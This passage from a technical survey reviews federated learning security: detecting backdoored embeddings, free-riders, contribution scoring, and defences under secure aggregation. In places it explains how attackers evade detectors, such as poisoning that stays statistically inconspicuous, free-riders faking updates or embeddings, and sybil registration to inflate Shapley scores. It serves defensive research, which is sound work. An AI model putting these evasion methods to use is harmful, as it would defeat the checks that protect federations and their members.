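The detection ROC-AUC was close to 1.0 for highly effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks with a success rate below 20%. The active party has the labels during training, so it can compare another party's embeddings within each class. At inference it has to compare them with all of that party's training embeddings, but the two versions agreed closely, with a correlation of up to 0.98.

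This test has an advantage over the defences in the previous table because it compares each party only with itself. It therefore works with a single supplier and shows whose embedding is abnormal.

Even with a high ROC-AUC, the active party still has to choose a threshold. If the reference data is clean, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the reference values would flag about 1% of honest embeddings. But suppose the wearable maker added a large trigger to 5% of its training records. The top 5% of the reference values would then all come from triggered embeddings, and the same 99th-percentile rule would catch only about a fifth of similar triggers at inference. The score would still rank triggered embeddings above clean ones, but the threshold depends on clean reference data, which the study's threat model doesn't allow.

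### Attackers who adapt to the score

None of the nine attackers tried to avoid this score. BackSplitVFL limits the size of its embeddings, but only to the maximum found in clean data, and embeddings that large are very unusual.

Effective attacks may need large values. In a federation of 16 parties, the attacker supplies only a sixteenth of the top model's input and has to outweigh the other 15. With two parties it supplies half, so it should have less need for large values. This fits BVBench's results on Vehicle, where average attack success was 73.7% without a defence and 73.8% with normalised embeddings, so the overall size of the embedding can't have been essential there. A single number could still stand out within a normalised embedding.

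Liu and colleagues tested a related check against their inference-only attack. The active party records the maximum length of each party's embeddings once training has settled, then replaces any longer embedding at inference. This reduced attack success to 0.1% on MNIST and 6.6% on a set of clothing images, but left it at 36.5% on CIFAR-10 and 62.8% on CINIC-10. They explain that honest embeddings vary more on complex data, which leaves more room for false ones. Using a percentile instead of the maximum would be stricter but would cause more false alarms.

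Researchers have also begun to design attacks to avoid detection. *Silent Poisoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that keep embeddings statistically consistent with honest ones and still often succeed. Similarly, for centralised machine learning, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) notes that defences which separate poisoned examples from clean ones work against many attacks, but that an attacker who knows about them can make the two overlap. The strong link between success and visibility in BVBench is therefore best understood as a fact about existing attacks, not as proof that an effective, inconspicuous attack is impossible.

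Shui and colleagues already consider size a poor guide. Their plots of two attacks, one of them VILLAIN, show poisoned and clean embeddings overlapping heavily. This seems to contradict BVBench, but the plots combine all the parties' embeddings, which could easily obscure an anomaly in one party's embeddings.

Their alternative, ProtoGuard-SL, filters training records by whether they resemble their class in the usual way.

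1. For each class, the active party takes the median of every number in the combined embeddings. The result is the class's prototype.
2. It describes each record by its cosine similarity to every prototype. A typical low-risk customer might score 0.9 for "low risk", 0.5 for "medium risk" and 0.1 for "high risk".
3. It takes the median of these descriptions within each class and measures how far each record lies from it.
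4. It ranks the records in each class by this distance and removes those that deviate most.

Shui and colleagues report attack success of 3% to 8%. However, their default setting keeps only the half or so of each class that deviates least. If that setting isn't a misprint, the method discards about half of all training records even when nobody has attacked. They also report up to 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from fully connected networks, which usually do much worse on photographs. Comparing patterns across classes may still be useful, but these results need repeating. The method also doesn't show which party is responsible for an attack, because it works on combined embeddings.

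### Colluding and competing attackers

Suppliers may also work together. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of an enemy that captures several drones or mobile devices and coordinates the false data they send to a command centre.

Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of attackers on NUSWIDE. Two attackers who wanted the same prediction were substantially more successful than one alone, while two who wanted different predictions interfered with each other and succeeded less often. An active party can't rely on this interference for protection, since its prediction may still be wrong when neither attacker gets the one it wanted.

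Pairs of attackers with a common goal succeeded about as often with the defences as without them. When the attackers had different goals, VFLIP sometimes suppressed one attacker's backdoor and made the other's more successful. This would happen if VFLIP again pushed nearly every prediction towards one class and one of the attackers wanted that class.

These findings conflict with Cho and colleagues' test of three colluding attackers among eight parties, in which VFLIP kept attack success below 18%. Given the doubts about BVBench's version of VFLIP, the benchmark's results don't settle whether VFLIP withstands collusion. Still, collusion should weaken any method in which parties vote on one another. Comparing each party with its own past behavior avoids that problem, but two attackers might each need a smaller change than one acting alone, which would make both harder to detect. BVBench doesn't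 report stealthiness scores for pairs of attackers.

### Limits of the benchmark

BVBench covers only neural networks and tasks where each record has a single label, so its results may not apply to vertical systems that use decision trees. It also leaves out both ProtoGuard-SL and Hu and colleagues' FILTER, which act during training. Zhao and colleagues argue that the training stage deserves more attention because acting early spares the active party extra work at inference.

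The datasets are also not fully realistic. Their records come already matched, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector can distinguish a false embedding from an honest one computed for the wrong customer. Zhao and colleagues measure how often defences detect attacked records, but they don't report how often a defence blamed the right supplier or an honest one.

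## How can free-riders be told from honest participants with little to add?

The detectors described so far look for participants that harm the model. A free-rider usually wants the model to succeed, so it tries to send something harmless. The server therefore has to look for missing work instead of damage. But an honest participant may also change the model very little if it has few records, or if its features duplicate another participant's.

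### Returning the server's own model

The simplest free-rider in a horizontal system sends back the weights it has just received. Fraboni and colleagues proved that this slows training down without changing where it ends. Let $h(w_t)$ be the average of the honest clients' weights after they have trained, and $m$ the share of all records that the free-riders claim to hold. The new model is then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-m)\,h(w_t) + m\,w_t$$

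Suppose honest training converges to the weights $w^*$, with each round multiplying the remaining distance by $a$. If free-riders claim a fraction $m$ of the records, each round multiplies the distance by $m + (1-m)a$ instead. This is still less than 1, so the model converges to $w^*$ more slowly. If $a$ is 0.5, honest clients alone remove 99% of the distance in 7 rounds. This takes 17 rounds if free-riders claim half the records, and 90 rounds if they claim 90%.

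Fraboni and colleagues' full proof also accounts for the randomness of training on small batches. It assumes that ordinary Federated Averaging converges and that each client's loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its minimum. Under these assumptions, the expected difference between the models trained with and without free-riders shrinks to zero, but the random variation in that difference grows with the number of records the free-riders claim to have.

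Because a server can easily spot unchanged weights, the free-rider may add random noise that fades during training, as an honest client's noise tends to do. The model still converges to the same point. The free-rider needs no data for this, since it can set the size of the noise from how much the global model changed in the first round.

In Fraboni and colleagues' experiments, five honest clients trained alongside free-riders that made up about 15%, 50% or 90% of all clients. When the task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, the final accuracy stayed within the range seen in 30 runs without free-riders. With 90% free-riders, however, the training loss fell so slowly that it was still far from its minimum at the end.

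### Why distance doesn't help

Lin and colleagues describe another disguise, the delta-weights attack. The free-rider sends the difference between the last two global models, which is roughly the average of everyone's previous updates.

Suppose each honest update is $g + e_i$, where $g$ is the shared direction of training and $e_i$ is client $i$'s deviation, with a typical squared length of $s^2$. If the deviations are unrelated and $g$ changes slowly, the typical squared distances are as follows.

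| Pair of updates | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Two honest clients | $2s^2$ |
| Honest client and delta-weights free-rider | about $s^2$ |
| Honest client and unchanged model | $s^2 + \lVert g \rVert^2$ |

The delta-weights free-rider is closer to each honest client than the honest clients are to one another, so Krum would tend to choose it. The unchanged model is also closer whenever $g$ is shorter than $s$, which is likely near the end of training. A server that removed the most distant updates would therefore remove honest clients first.

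Several delta-weights free-riders would send identical updates, which FoolsGold or a simple search for duplicates would catch. But if each adds noise with a squared length of $s^2$, its squared distance from every other client rises to $2s^2$, the same as between two honest clients.

### STD-DAGMM

Lin and colleagues' detector looks for subtler patterns in the updates. It extends DAGMM, an existing method for finding outliers in high-dimensional data.

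1. The server writes each client's update as one long list of numbers, about 200,000 for the digit-reading network in their tests.
2. An autoencoder compresses each list to a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them.
3. The server adds three more numbers to the compressed version: the distance between the original and rebuilt lists, the cosine distance between them, and the standard deviation of the original list.
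4. A second network fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the resulting summaries, to learn which summaries are common.
5. Each client receives an "energy", which is high if its summary $z$ is uncommon:

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of the $k$-th distribution in the mixture, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are its centre and spread. The server flags the clients with the highest energy as suspicious.

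Lin and colleagues added the standard deviation to DAGMM and tested the combination on 100 simulated clients, one of them a free-rider. When the free-rider sent small random numbers, an autoencoder alone gave it the lowest error of any client, apparently because such small numbers are easy to reproduce. DAGMM caught this free-rider, but early in training it missed the delta-weights attack when the server applied only about 30% of the average update in each round. The fake update was then much smaller than an honest one, so its standard deviation was visibly different. When the server applied the whole average, the fake update's standard deviation looked normal in the early rounds, but DAGMM detected the attack. Combining DAGMM with the standard deviation caught the free-rider in both cases, and also when it added noise to imitate an honest client's standard deviation.

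When 20 of the 100 clients were free-riders, Lin and colleagues found no threshold that completely separated the free-riders from the honest clients. They note that they tested only one small network on MNIST.

Free-riders were much easier to catch when clients joined only some of the rounds, as some privacy schemes require. The last two global models a free-rider had received were then several rounds apart, so the difference between them was much larger than an honest update. STD-DAGMM detected all 20 free-riders in this setting.

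### Looking for traces of training

*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) looks for direct evidence that a client has trained. Its four tests adapt techniques attackers use to extract private information from updates.

Two of the tests use membership inference, which estimates whether a model was trained on a particular example. In each round, the server sends all clients the same 100 labelled examples, called canaries, to train on after their own data.

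- The loss test measures each returned model's error on the canaries. A client that skipped them should have an unusually high error.
- The cosine test compares the client's update with the gradients of the canaries and with those of similar examples that the server kept back. In a large network, different examples tend to have gradients at nearly right angles, so an update should resemble the canaries' gradients only if the client trained on them. If a statistical test finds no difference between the two groups, the server flags the client.

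The other two use property inference. The server uses the changes in the last layer to estimate what share of the client's records has each label. It does this with artificial examples made from noise, so it needs no real data.

- The consistency test measures how much the estimated label mix changes between rounds. A free-rider's mix may change unusually little or unusually much.
- The diversity test checks whether the client's mix is a blend of the average mix across all clients and a uniform mix. A free-rider that copies the global update should resemble the first, and one that sends noise should resemble the second.

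Suppose there are three diagnoses, with average shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A client with estimated shares of 45%, 31% and 24% would be suspicious, because 0.7 times the average mix plus 0.3 times the uniform mix gives exactly these numbers. But a general hospital with typical patients could have the same shares. With only two diagnoses, the test would be useless, since some combination of the two mixes would normally fit any client exactly. This may partly explain why the test did better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10.

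Recasens and colleagues report F1 scores with free-riders as the positive class. For comparison, the two tables below add the score of a detector that flags every client. The first table covers 100 clients with evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data and free-riders that use delta weights with added noise.

| Method | 10 free-riders | 20 free-riders | 40 free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everybody | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
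| Cosine test | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Loss test | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Consistency test | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Diversity test | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Length of the update | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| STD-DAGMM | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The cosine test checks each client separately, so having many free-riders doesn't weaken it. STD-DAGMM did far worse than in Lin and colleagues' tests, and with 20 or more free-riders it scored below the baseline. It also took about 17 seconds per round, compared with 2 seconds for the cosine test and 0.3 seconds for the tests of label mix.

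The second table covers eight clients, including one free-rider that scales its fake update to match the lengths and angles of honest updates.

| Method | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, very uneven | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-100, very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everybody | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Loss test | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Cosine test | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Consistency test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
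| Diversity test | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Length of the update | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

On very uneven data, only the diversity test remained clearly useful on both datasets. The loss test probably works less well because a client that has never seen some classes does badly on canaries from those classes, even after training on the canaries. Measuring only the update's length was a reasonable alternative, and it often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 against the cruder attacks in Recasens and colleagues' other experiments.

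All the tests except the cosine test flag any client whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average. If every client were honest and the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 32% of them. In a consortium of eight honest hospitals, it would flag two or three in a typical round. The tables don't show this problem because every experiment in them includes free-riders.

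Passing a canary test also shows only that a client trained on the canaries. Recasens and colleagues tried a free-rider that trained on nothing else. It passed the cosine test, but the loss test could still distinguish it from honest clients. They recommend using the tests of label mix against such free-riders.

### FRIDA and privacy

FRIDA relies on information leaks that privacy protection is supposed to prevent. To check that a hospital has trained the model, the server estimates how common each diagnosis is among the hospital's patients. The hospital may have joined the federation to avoid revealing this information. Recasens and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that clients should know about the tests.

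They also tested honest clients that hide their data by adding noise to their training, a technique called local differential privacy. With one free-rider among eight clients, the cosine test's scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.25, about the same as flagging every client. The test may in fact have flagged nearly every client, because it flags any whose update shows no trace of the canaries, and the noise hides those traces.

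Recasens and colleagues conclude that the tests of label mix remain robust. This holds for some attacks, but the diversity test scored only 0.16 to 0.39 against noisy delta weights. The experiment may also overstate how well these tests work, because only honest clients added privacy noise. A free-rider could add the same noise, which would remove one of the differences between it and honest clients.

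They also propose using two servers, one that knows the clients' identities and one that sees the updates. The second server could then detect a free-rider without knowing who it was. But to withhold payment, the two servers would have to link the suspicious update to the client's identity. FRIDA can't be used if secure aggregation hides the individual updates altogether, because it needs to examine them.

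### Free-riders that start honestly

A company may train properly at first and stop later, when its computing budget shrinks or it decides the model is already good enough. Nakamura (2026) studies this case in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*. In an earlier method, WEF-defense, each client reports how many times each weight in one layer moved by more than the layer's average during local training. The method adds up these reports over all rounds, so a few honest rounds at the start can hide later free-riding.

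Nakamura's method, S2-WEF, judges every round separately.

1. The server subtracts the last two global models and works out what report a delta-weights free-rider would send.
2. It measures how closely each client's report resembles this simulated one.
3. It also measures how much each report differs from the other clients' reports, to catch free-riders that send random noise.
4. It divides the clients into two groups by these two scores. If the groups are clearly separate, it treats the group farther from the median client as suspicious.
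5. It flags that group only if at least half its members exceed a threshold on one of the scores.

In the main tests, one of ten clients stopped training after two rounds. S2-WEF's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack, and 0.86 in the other. STD-DAGMM was again erratic. On census records divided evenly among the clients, it scored 0.97 against a free-rider that added noise to the global model but 0.08 against one that used delta weights. This may be partly because Nakamura trained STD-DAGMM beforehand on honest updates and then redistributed the data, whereas Lin and colleagues fitted it to the same updates it was used to check.

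When no free-riders were present, S2-WEF flagged honest clients 8.8% of the time on the census records and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, so an honest company would be wrongly flagged in about one round in ten or eleven.

S2-WEF also requires an honest majority. Nakamura argues that free-riders wouldn't want to be in the majority because the model would probably not improve. Fraboni and colleagues' results weaken this argument, since their model reached a similar accuracy with 90% free-riders. Each free-rider may also assume that the others are doing the work.

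The server can't check these reports, just as it can't check clients' loss reports. A client that trained honestly for two rounds could later imitate its two genuine reports. To counter this, Nakamura suggests asking about a randomly chosen layer each round.

Some free-riders train on very little data. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a client that copies a very small dataset until it looks as large as the other clients' datasets. The server scores each client's contribution from its gradients and flags outliers. With one such free-rider among five clients, the method sometimes flagged an honest client early in training but worked well later. A small clinic that reported its true size would have equally little to add to the model, so this client is dishonest because it overstates how much data it has.

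### Worthless embeddings

In the vertical scheme, a free-rider can collect its fee by sending meaningless embeddings. The active party can't apply FRIDA's tests, because it receives no updates and has no canaries that fit every party's features.

Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *PVF-FD*, propose what they describe as the first method for detecting free-riders in vertical federated learning. They give the parties a second task during training, which encourages honest parties to capture information that they share with the active party. Honest parties' embeddings should then have a distribution closer to the active party's than a free-rider's embeddings do. The method measures the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $x$ and $x'$ are embeddings from one party, $y$ and $y'$ are embeddings from another, and $k$ measures how similar two embeddings are, then

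$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over randomly chosen embeddings. Suppose the average similarity within each party is 0.8. If the average similarity between the insurer and the health centre is 0.7, the squared discrepancy is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.2. For a free-rider whose embeddings have an average similarity of only 0.3 to the insurer's, it is 1.0.

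The comparison makes sense only because the second task gives the parties a reason to make their embeddings comparable. PVF-FD performs both tasks on encrypted embeddings, because an active party that saw the unencrypted ones could try to reconstruct the features behind them. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Liu, Hua and colleagues report that PVF-FD detects free-riders effectively, reduces communication and maintains the main model's performance.

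The measure has two possible weaknesses. First, the MMD compares whole distributions, so on its own it wouldn't detect a party that sent realistic embeddings under the wrong customers' identifiers. Second, suppliers are most valuable when they add information the active party lacks, but such a supplier might look more like a free-rider than one with redundant data does. For example, a health centre whose records have little in common with the insurer's might find the second task difficult.

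### Measuring what a party adds

The active party can instead measure how much each supplier improves the model. *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists leaving one party out and the Shapley value among the main techniques, and mentions finding possible free-riders as one use.

Let $v(S)$ be the model's accuracy with the group of suppliers $S$, and let $N$ be the group of all $M$ suppliers. Leaving one out gives supplier $i$ the score

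$$L_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, from game theory, instead averages the improvement that the supplier brings when it joins each possible group of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose an insurer's model has an accuracy of 0.5 without any suppliers. Supplier A or supplier B alone raises it to 0.8, and the two together also give 0.8, because both have the same step counts. If the insurer leaves out A, it still has B, so accuracy stays at 0.8 and A's score is zero. B's score is zero for the same reason. Supplier C's score is also zero, because C adds nothing to any group. If the insurer stopped paying everyone with a score of zero, it would lose all three suppliers and its accuracy would fall back to 0.5.

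For the Shapley value, imagine the suppliers joining one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives A and B 0.15 each and C zero, which adds up to the total improvement of 0.3. Leave-one-out scoring can also give too much credit. If A and B were useless separately but raised accuracy to 0.8 together, it would give each of them 0.3, and the sum would be twice the total improvement. The Shapley value would still give each 0.15.

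The drawback of the Shapley value is that computing it requires the accuracy for every possible group of suppliers, which means 8 groups for three suppliers and 1,024 for ten. A horizontal server can approximate each group's model with little computation by averaging different sets of updates it already has. A vertical top model takes embeddings from every supplier as input, so the direct method is to train a new model for every group.

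*Fair and Efficient Contribution Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2022) avoids retraining by computing each party's Shapley value at intervals during training. The value of a group of parties in one interval is how much the loss falls when the model uses the latest embeddings from the group's members and the previous embeddings from everyone else. Each party's final score is the average of its Shapley values over all the intervals.

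They tested this on four datasets, adding five parties with random features to between 3 and 15 regular ones. Across all tests, each random party received between 0.01% and 2.37% of the total value, and the regular parties together received at least 91.9%. The two groups clearly differ, but the combined figure doesn't show whether any individual regular party scored as low as a random one.

*PS-MI* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2025) values each party's features by how much information they carry about the labels, without training a model for each group. The researchers report that it is more accurate than five earlier methods and up to 592 times as fast. This should help an insurer decide which data to buy, but it can't show whether the supplier will later send embeddings computed from that data.

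### Gaming the scores

A supplier can raise its share of the Shapley value by pretending to be two suppliers. If A registers a second company with the same step counts, three suppliers share the improvement of 0.3 equally, so A's two companies get 0.2 in total and B gets 0.1. Fan and colleagues noticed the same problem with their method and suggest testing for extremely similar datasets before training. In the original example, however, that test could exclude A or B even though both are honest.

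A free-rider with no features could also exploit a score that depends on the training records. It could start with a random embedding for each customer and simply adjust that embedding whenever the insurer returns a gradient:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i - \eta\, g_i$$

Because the gradients depend on the labels, these embeddings would gradually come to reflect each customer's label. They would lower the training loss and could therefore score highly under Fan and colleagues' method, but they would be useless for new applicants. Fan and colleagues' tests don't cover this trick, because the parties with random features trained ordinary models on them. The insurer should measure contributions on customers whose labels have never influenced the gradients it returned.

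### What does a low score prove?

A reliable score of zero on such customers is a good reason to stop paying C for its data, but it isn't evidence of fraud. C might be sending random numbers, but it might also be an honest company whose data is irrelevant to insurance risk, or whose software mistakenly attaches each embedding to the wrong customer. Even a useful party can score badly under some methods. Fan and colleagues' method gives a party zero for any interval in which its embeddings don't change, so a party that starts with an excellent, fully trained bottom model and never updates it would score zero throughout. In their version for parties that work at different speeds, a party that communicates less often gets a lower score than another with identical data.

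Evidence of intent has to come from what the participant did, and in the horizontal scheme the server can sometimes get it. If a client that says it trained on 5,000 patients returns the global model unchanged round after round, its claim is almost certainly false, though a software fault is possible. An honest clinic with 50 patients should pass the canary test even if its update hardly improves the model. The server can therefore use separate tests for whether a client did the training and whether its update is useful, at least when client data is fairly even.

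An active party can judge a supplier's usefulness well, because it holds the labels and can measure how its predictions change without that supplier. It has much weaker evidence of the supplier's effort. It could ask for the same customer's embedding twice while the bottom models are fixed, and a supplier that makes up new random numbers each time would give different answers. But a free-rider could store its made-up embeddings or calculate them from the customer's identifier. The earlier test of whether embeddings move in the right direction after training wouldn't help either, because the free-rider that adjusts its embeddings directly would pass. To show that a supplier has no real data behind its embeddings, the insurer would probably have to audit the supplier's records or verify its computation.

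## What can be checked when contributions are encrypted or computed out of sight?

Most of the horizontal detectors described so far, from Krum to FLForensics, need access to each client's update. But the server may be able to reconstruct some of a client's training data from its update. To prevent this, some federations hide the individual updates, which leaves the server with much less evidence about which clients are malicious.

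### How secure aggregation hides an update

In the usual form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel out in the total. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 5. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 9.

- A sends 2 + 7 + 4 = 13.
- B sends 3 − 7 + 9 = 5.
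- C sends 5 − 4 − 9 = −8.

The three messages add up to 10, the same as 2 + 3 + 5. Real protocols do this for every weight in the model, with random numbers from a very large range, and have extra steps for clients that drop out partway through.

The random numbers also hide a malicious client's update. If C's update were 500 instead of 5, C would send 487 instead of −8, and a server that doesn't know the random numbers would have no more reason to suspect one than the other. The server can still test the new global model and may notice that it has become worse, but the test doesn't show which client is responsible.

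*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier attempts to defend such a system. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui's method uses several secure sums to approximate the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. This is robust aggregation, so it doesn't identify anyone. The method of So, Güler and Avestimehr shows the server the distances between updates but not the updates themselves, which is enough to run Multi-Krum. It isn't clear how much private information the distances reveal.

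### Testing groups of clients

FedGT is based on group testing, which goes back to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman. A laboratory that expects few infections can mix several people's blood samples and test the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the group with one test. If the groups overlap, the pattern of positive results can also show who is infected.

Suppose six clients, A to F, form the groups ABC, ADE and BDF. The server learns only the sum of the updates in each group and tests each sum for signs of poisoning. If the tests are always right, a single malicious client produces one of these patterns:

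| Malicious client | ABC | ADE | BDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad | Bad | Good |
| B | Bad | Good | Bad |
| C | Bad | Good | Good |
| D | Good | Bad | Bad |
| E | Good | Bad | Good |
| F | Good | Good | Bad |

Every row is different, so three tests are enough to identify one malicious client among six. But if C and E are both malicious, ABC and ADE are bad and BDF is good, just as if A were the only attacker. A server that assumed there was only one attacker would expel A, which is innocent, and keep both attackers. Of the 15 possible pairs of attackers, nine give the same results as a single attacker, and the other six make all three groups bad.

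FedGT handles this ambiguity with probabilities. Suppose each client independently has a 10% chance of being malicious, and the server sees A's pattern. The good result for BDF clears B, D and F. The possible culprits are then A alone, A with C or E or both, or C and E without A. Weighting each case by its prior probability gives A a 92% chance of being malicious, and C and E 17% each. The server would have good reason to suspect A, but would be wrong about one time in twelve.

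In Xhemrishi and colleagues' main experiments, the procedure was as follows.

1. The server assigned 15 clients to eight overlapping groups of four. It took the pattern from an error-correcting code, which is normally used to work out which parts of a message arrived damaged.
2. Each group used secure aggregation to send the server its members' combined model.
3. The server measured how well each combined model did on 100 labelled examples, and reduced the weights of its final layer to the one number that best separated the groups. It clustered the groups by these two measures. It treated the cluster with the best average performance as clean and every other group as contaminated.
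4. It calculated each client's probability of being malicious, assuming that each group test had a 5% chance of being wrong.
5. It removed the suspects and went back to ordinary secure aggregation with everyone else.

The last step has two versions. The counting version estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of clean groups and flags that many. The threshold version flags every client whose probability exceeds a threshold set to balance misses against false alarms.

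### The privacy cost

Smaller groups make it easier to find the attacker but hide each member less well. Overlapping groups can also reveal more than their size suggests, because the server can add and subtract their sums. In the six-client example, subtracting ADE from ABC cancels A and leaves B + C − D − E. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the arrangement is as private as secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients in any combination the server can calculate. For ABC, ADE and BDF, $r$ is 3. For the 15 clients in the experiments, it is 4, so a server that colluded with three members of a group could work out the fourth member's update. If the server saw only a single sum over all 15, it would have to collude with 14 clients to work out the remaining client's update.

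The server also needs to be careful after it expels somebody. If it removed A and then collected the sum of the same updates from the other five clients, it could calculate

$$(A+B+C) + (A+D+E) - (B+C+D+E+F) = 2A - F$$

which involves only two clients. Waiting for the next round's updates would avoid this. In the journal version of the paper, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) add an algorithm for choosing groups that keep to the intended level of privacy.

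Testing adds a modest amount of communication. Eight groups of four send 32 contributions instead of 15, so a testing round requires about twice as much communication as an ordinary one, and the experiments used only one testing round. The geometric median requires about three times as much as an ordinary round, and it does so in every round.

### How well did FedGT work?

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a set of skin images with uneven data across clients. In the targeted attack, malicious clients relabelled one class as another, for example by marking melanomas as harmless moles. In the untargeted attack, they shifted every label by one. The table shows the results with five malicious clients out of 15. The last column shows the results when the server already knows who the attackers are and removes them.

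| Measure | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, counting | FedGT, threshold | Attackers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: horses classified as deer | 38.4% | 25.2% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy, labels shifted | 49.1% | 78.5% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Skin images: melanomas classified as moles | 38.7% | 38.5% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| Skin images: accuracy, labels shifted | 42.6% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 50.1% | 58.9% |

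FedGT was clearly better than the geometric median against the targeted attack, but not always against the untargeted one. The server measured each group's performance on the class under attack, which gave FedGT some advantage against the targeted attack. A real server would have to identify that class, perhaps by monitoring all of them. None of these attacks used a trigger.

With the skin images, the threshold version did better on one measure than removing the actual attackers, which suggests that it also removed honest clients whose data biased the model towards "mole". In a run with no attackers, the model with FedGT misclassified 16% of melanomas as moles, compared with about 26% when the server kept every client. The server must have removed honest clients in that run, which helped the model on this measure.

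In a simulation of FedGT's decoding step, identifying attackers quickly became harder as their number grew. Xhemrishi and colleagues report the errors as half the sum of the misses and false alarms, each divided by 15. Converted to numbers of clients, the threshold version's errors were almost zero with one or two attackers, about two with three attackers, and 4.5 with five. A server that flagged nobody would make five mistakes in the last case. Errors rise because fewer groups are free of attackers. A group of four has a 73% chance of being clean with one attacker but only 15% with five, so the server can then clear the members of only about one of the eight groups. In the training experiments, the threshold version reduced the targeted attack almost as far as removing the known attackers did, so its mistakes there were probably mostly false alarms. FedGT is therefore better at protecting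 a model than at identifying attackers, unless attackers are rare.

FedGT also assumes that malicious clients train on data poisoned beforehand but otherwise follow the procedure. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat among established organisations such as banks and hospitals. A client that controlled its own messages could get another client flagged. In the six-client example, A could send an honest update to group ABC and a harmful one to group ADE. Only ADE would test as bad, and the server would wrongly flag E. A client could also behave well in the testing round and attack afterwards.

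### Changing the groups every round

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts clients in groups of three and changes the groups from round to round. The clients in a group mix their updates before sending them, and the server gives all three a bad score if their combined update makes the global model worse. The server expels a client that collects too many bad scores.

This works because a malicious client spoils its group's score in every round, while an honest client gets a bad score only when it has a malicious partner. If 20% of a large population of clients is malicious, an honest client has at least one malicious partner in $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of rounds. Over ten rounds it would get between three and four bad scores on average, compared with ten for the attacker. The paper reports that SMTFL located malicious clients with over 95% accuracy and a false alarm rate of at most 5%.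 However, it assumes that malicious clients attack in every round. A client that attacked in a fifth of rounds would be in a bad group about 49% of the time, which is much harder to distinguish from an honest client's 36%.

SMTFL also addresses FLForensics's problem with hidden updates by storing an encrypted copy of each client's updates, which the server can read only if a majority of clients agree. After identifying a malicious client, the server can use the stored updates to remove that client's influence from the model.

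### Attaching proofs to encrypted updates

Instead of testing sums, the server can ask each client to prove a statement about its hidden contribution. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic message that shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses such proofs to apply a rule much like FLTrust's to models that the server can't read.

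1. The server trains a baseline model, $W_0$, on its own clean data and sends it to every client along with the current global model.
2. Client $i$ trains its model, $W_i$, and calculates how much weight it should have in the average:

$$y_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{W_i \cdot W_0}{W_i \cdot W_i}\right)$$

3. It encrypts $W_i$ and attaches a proof that it calculated the fraction correctly from the encrypted model and used the encryption key it committed to at the start.
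4. It sends a share of a decryption key, with a proof that it made the share correctly. Together, the clients' shares unlock the weighted sum $\sum_i y_i W_i$ but not the individual models. This technique is called functional encryption.
5. The server checks the proofs and asks any client whose proof fails to try again. It then decrypts the sum and rescales it to the length of $W_0$.

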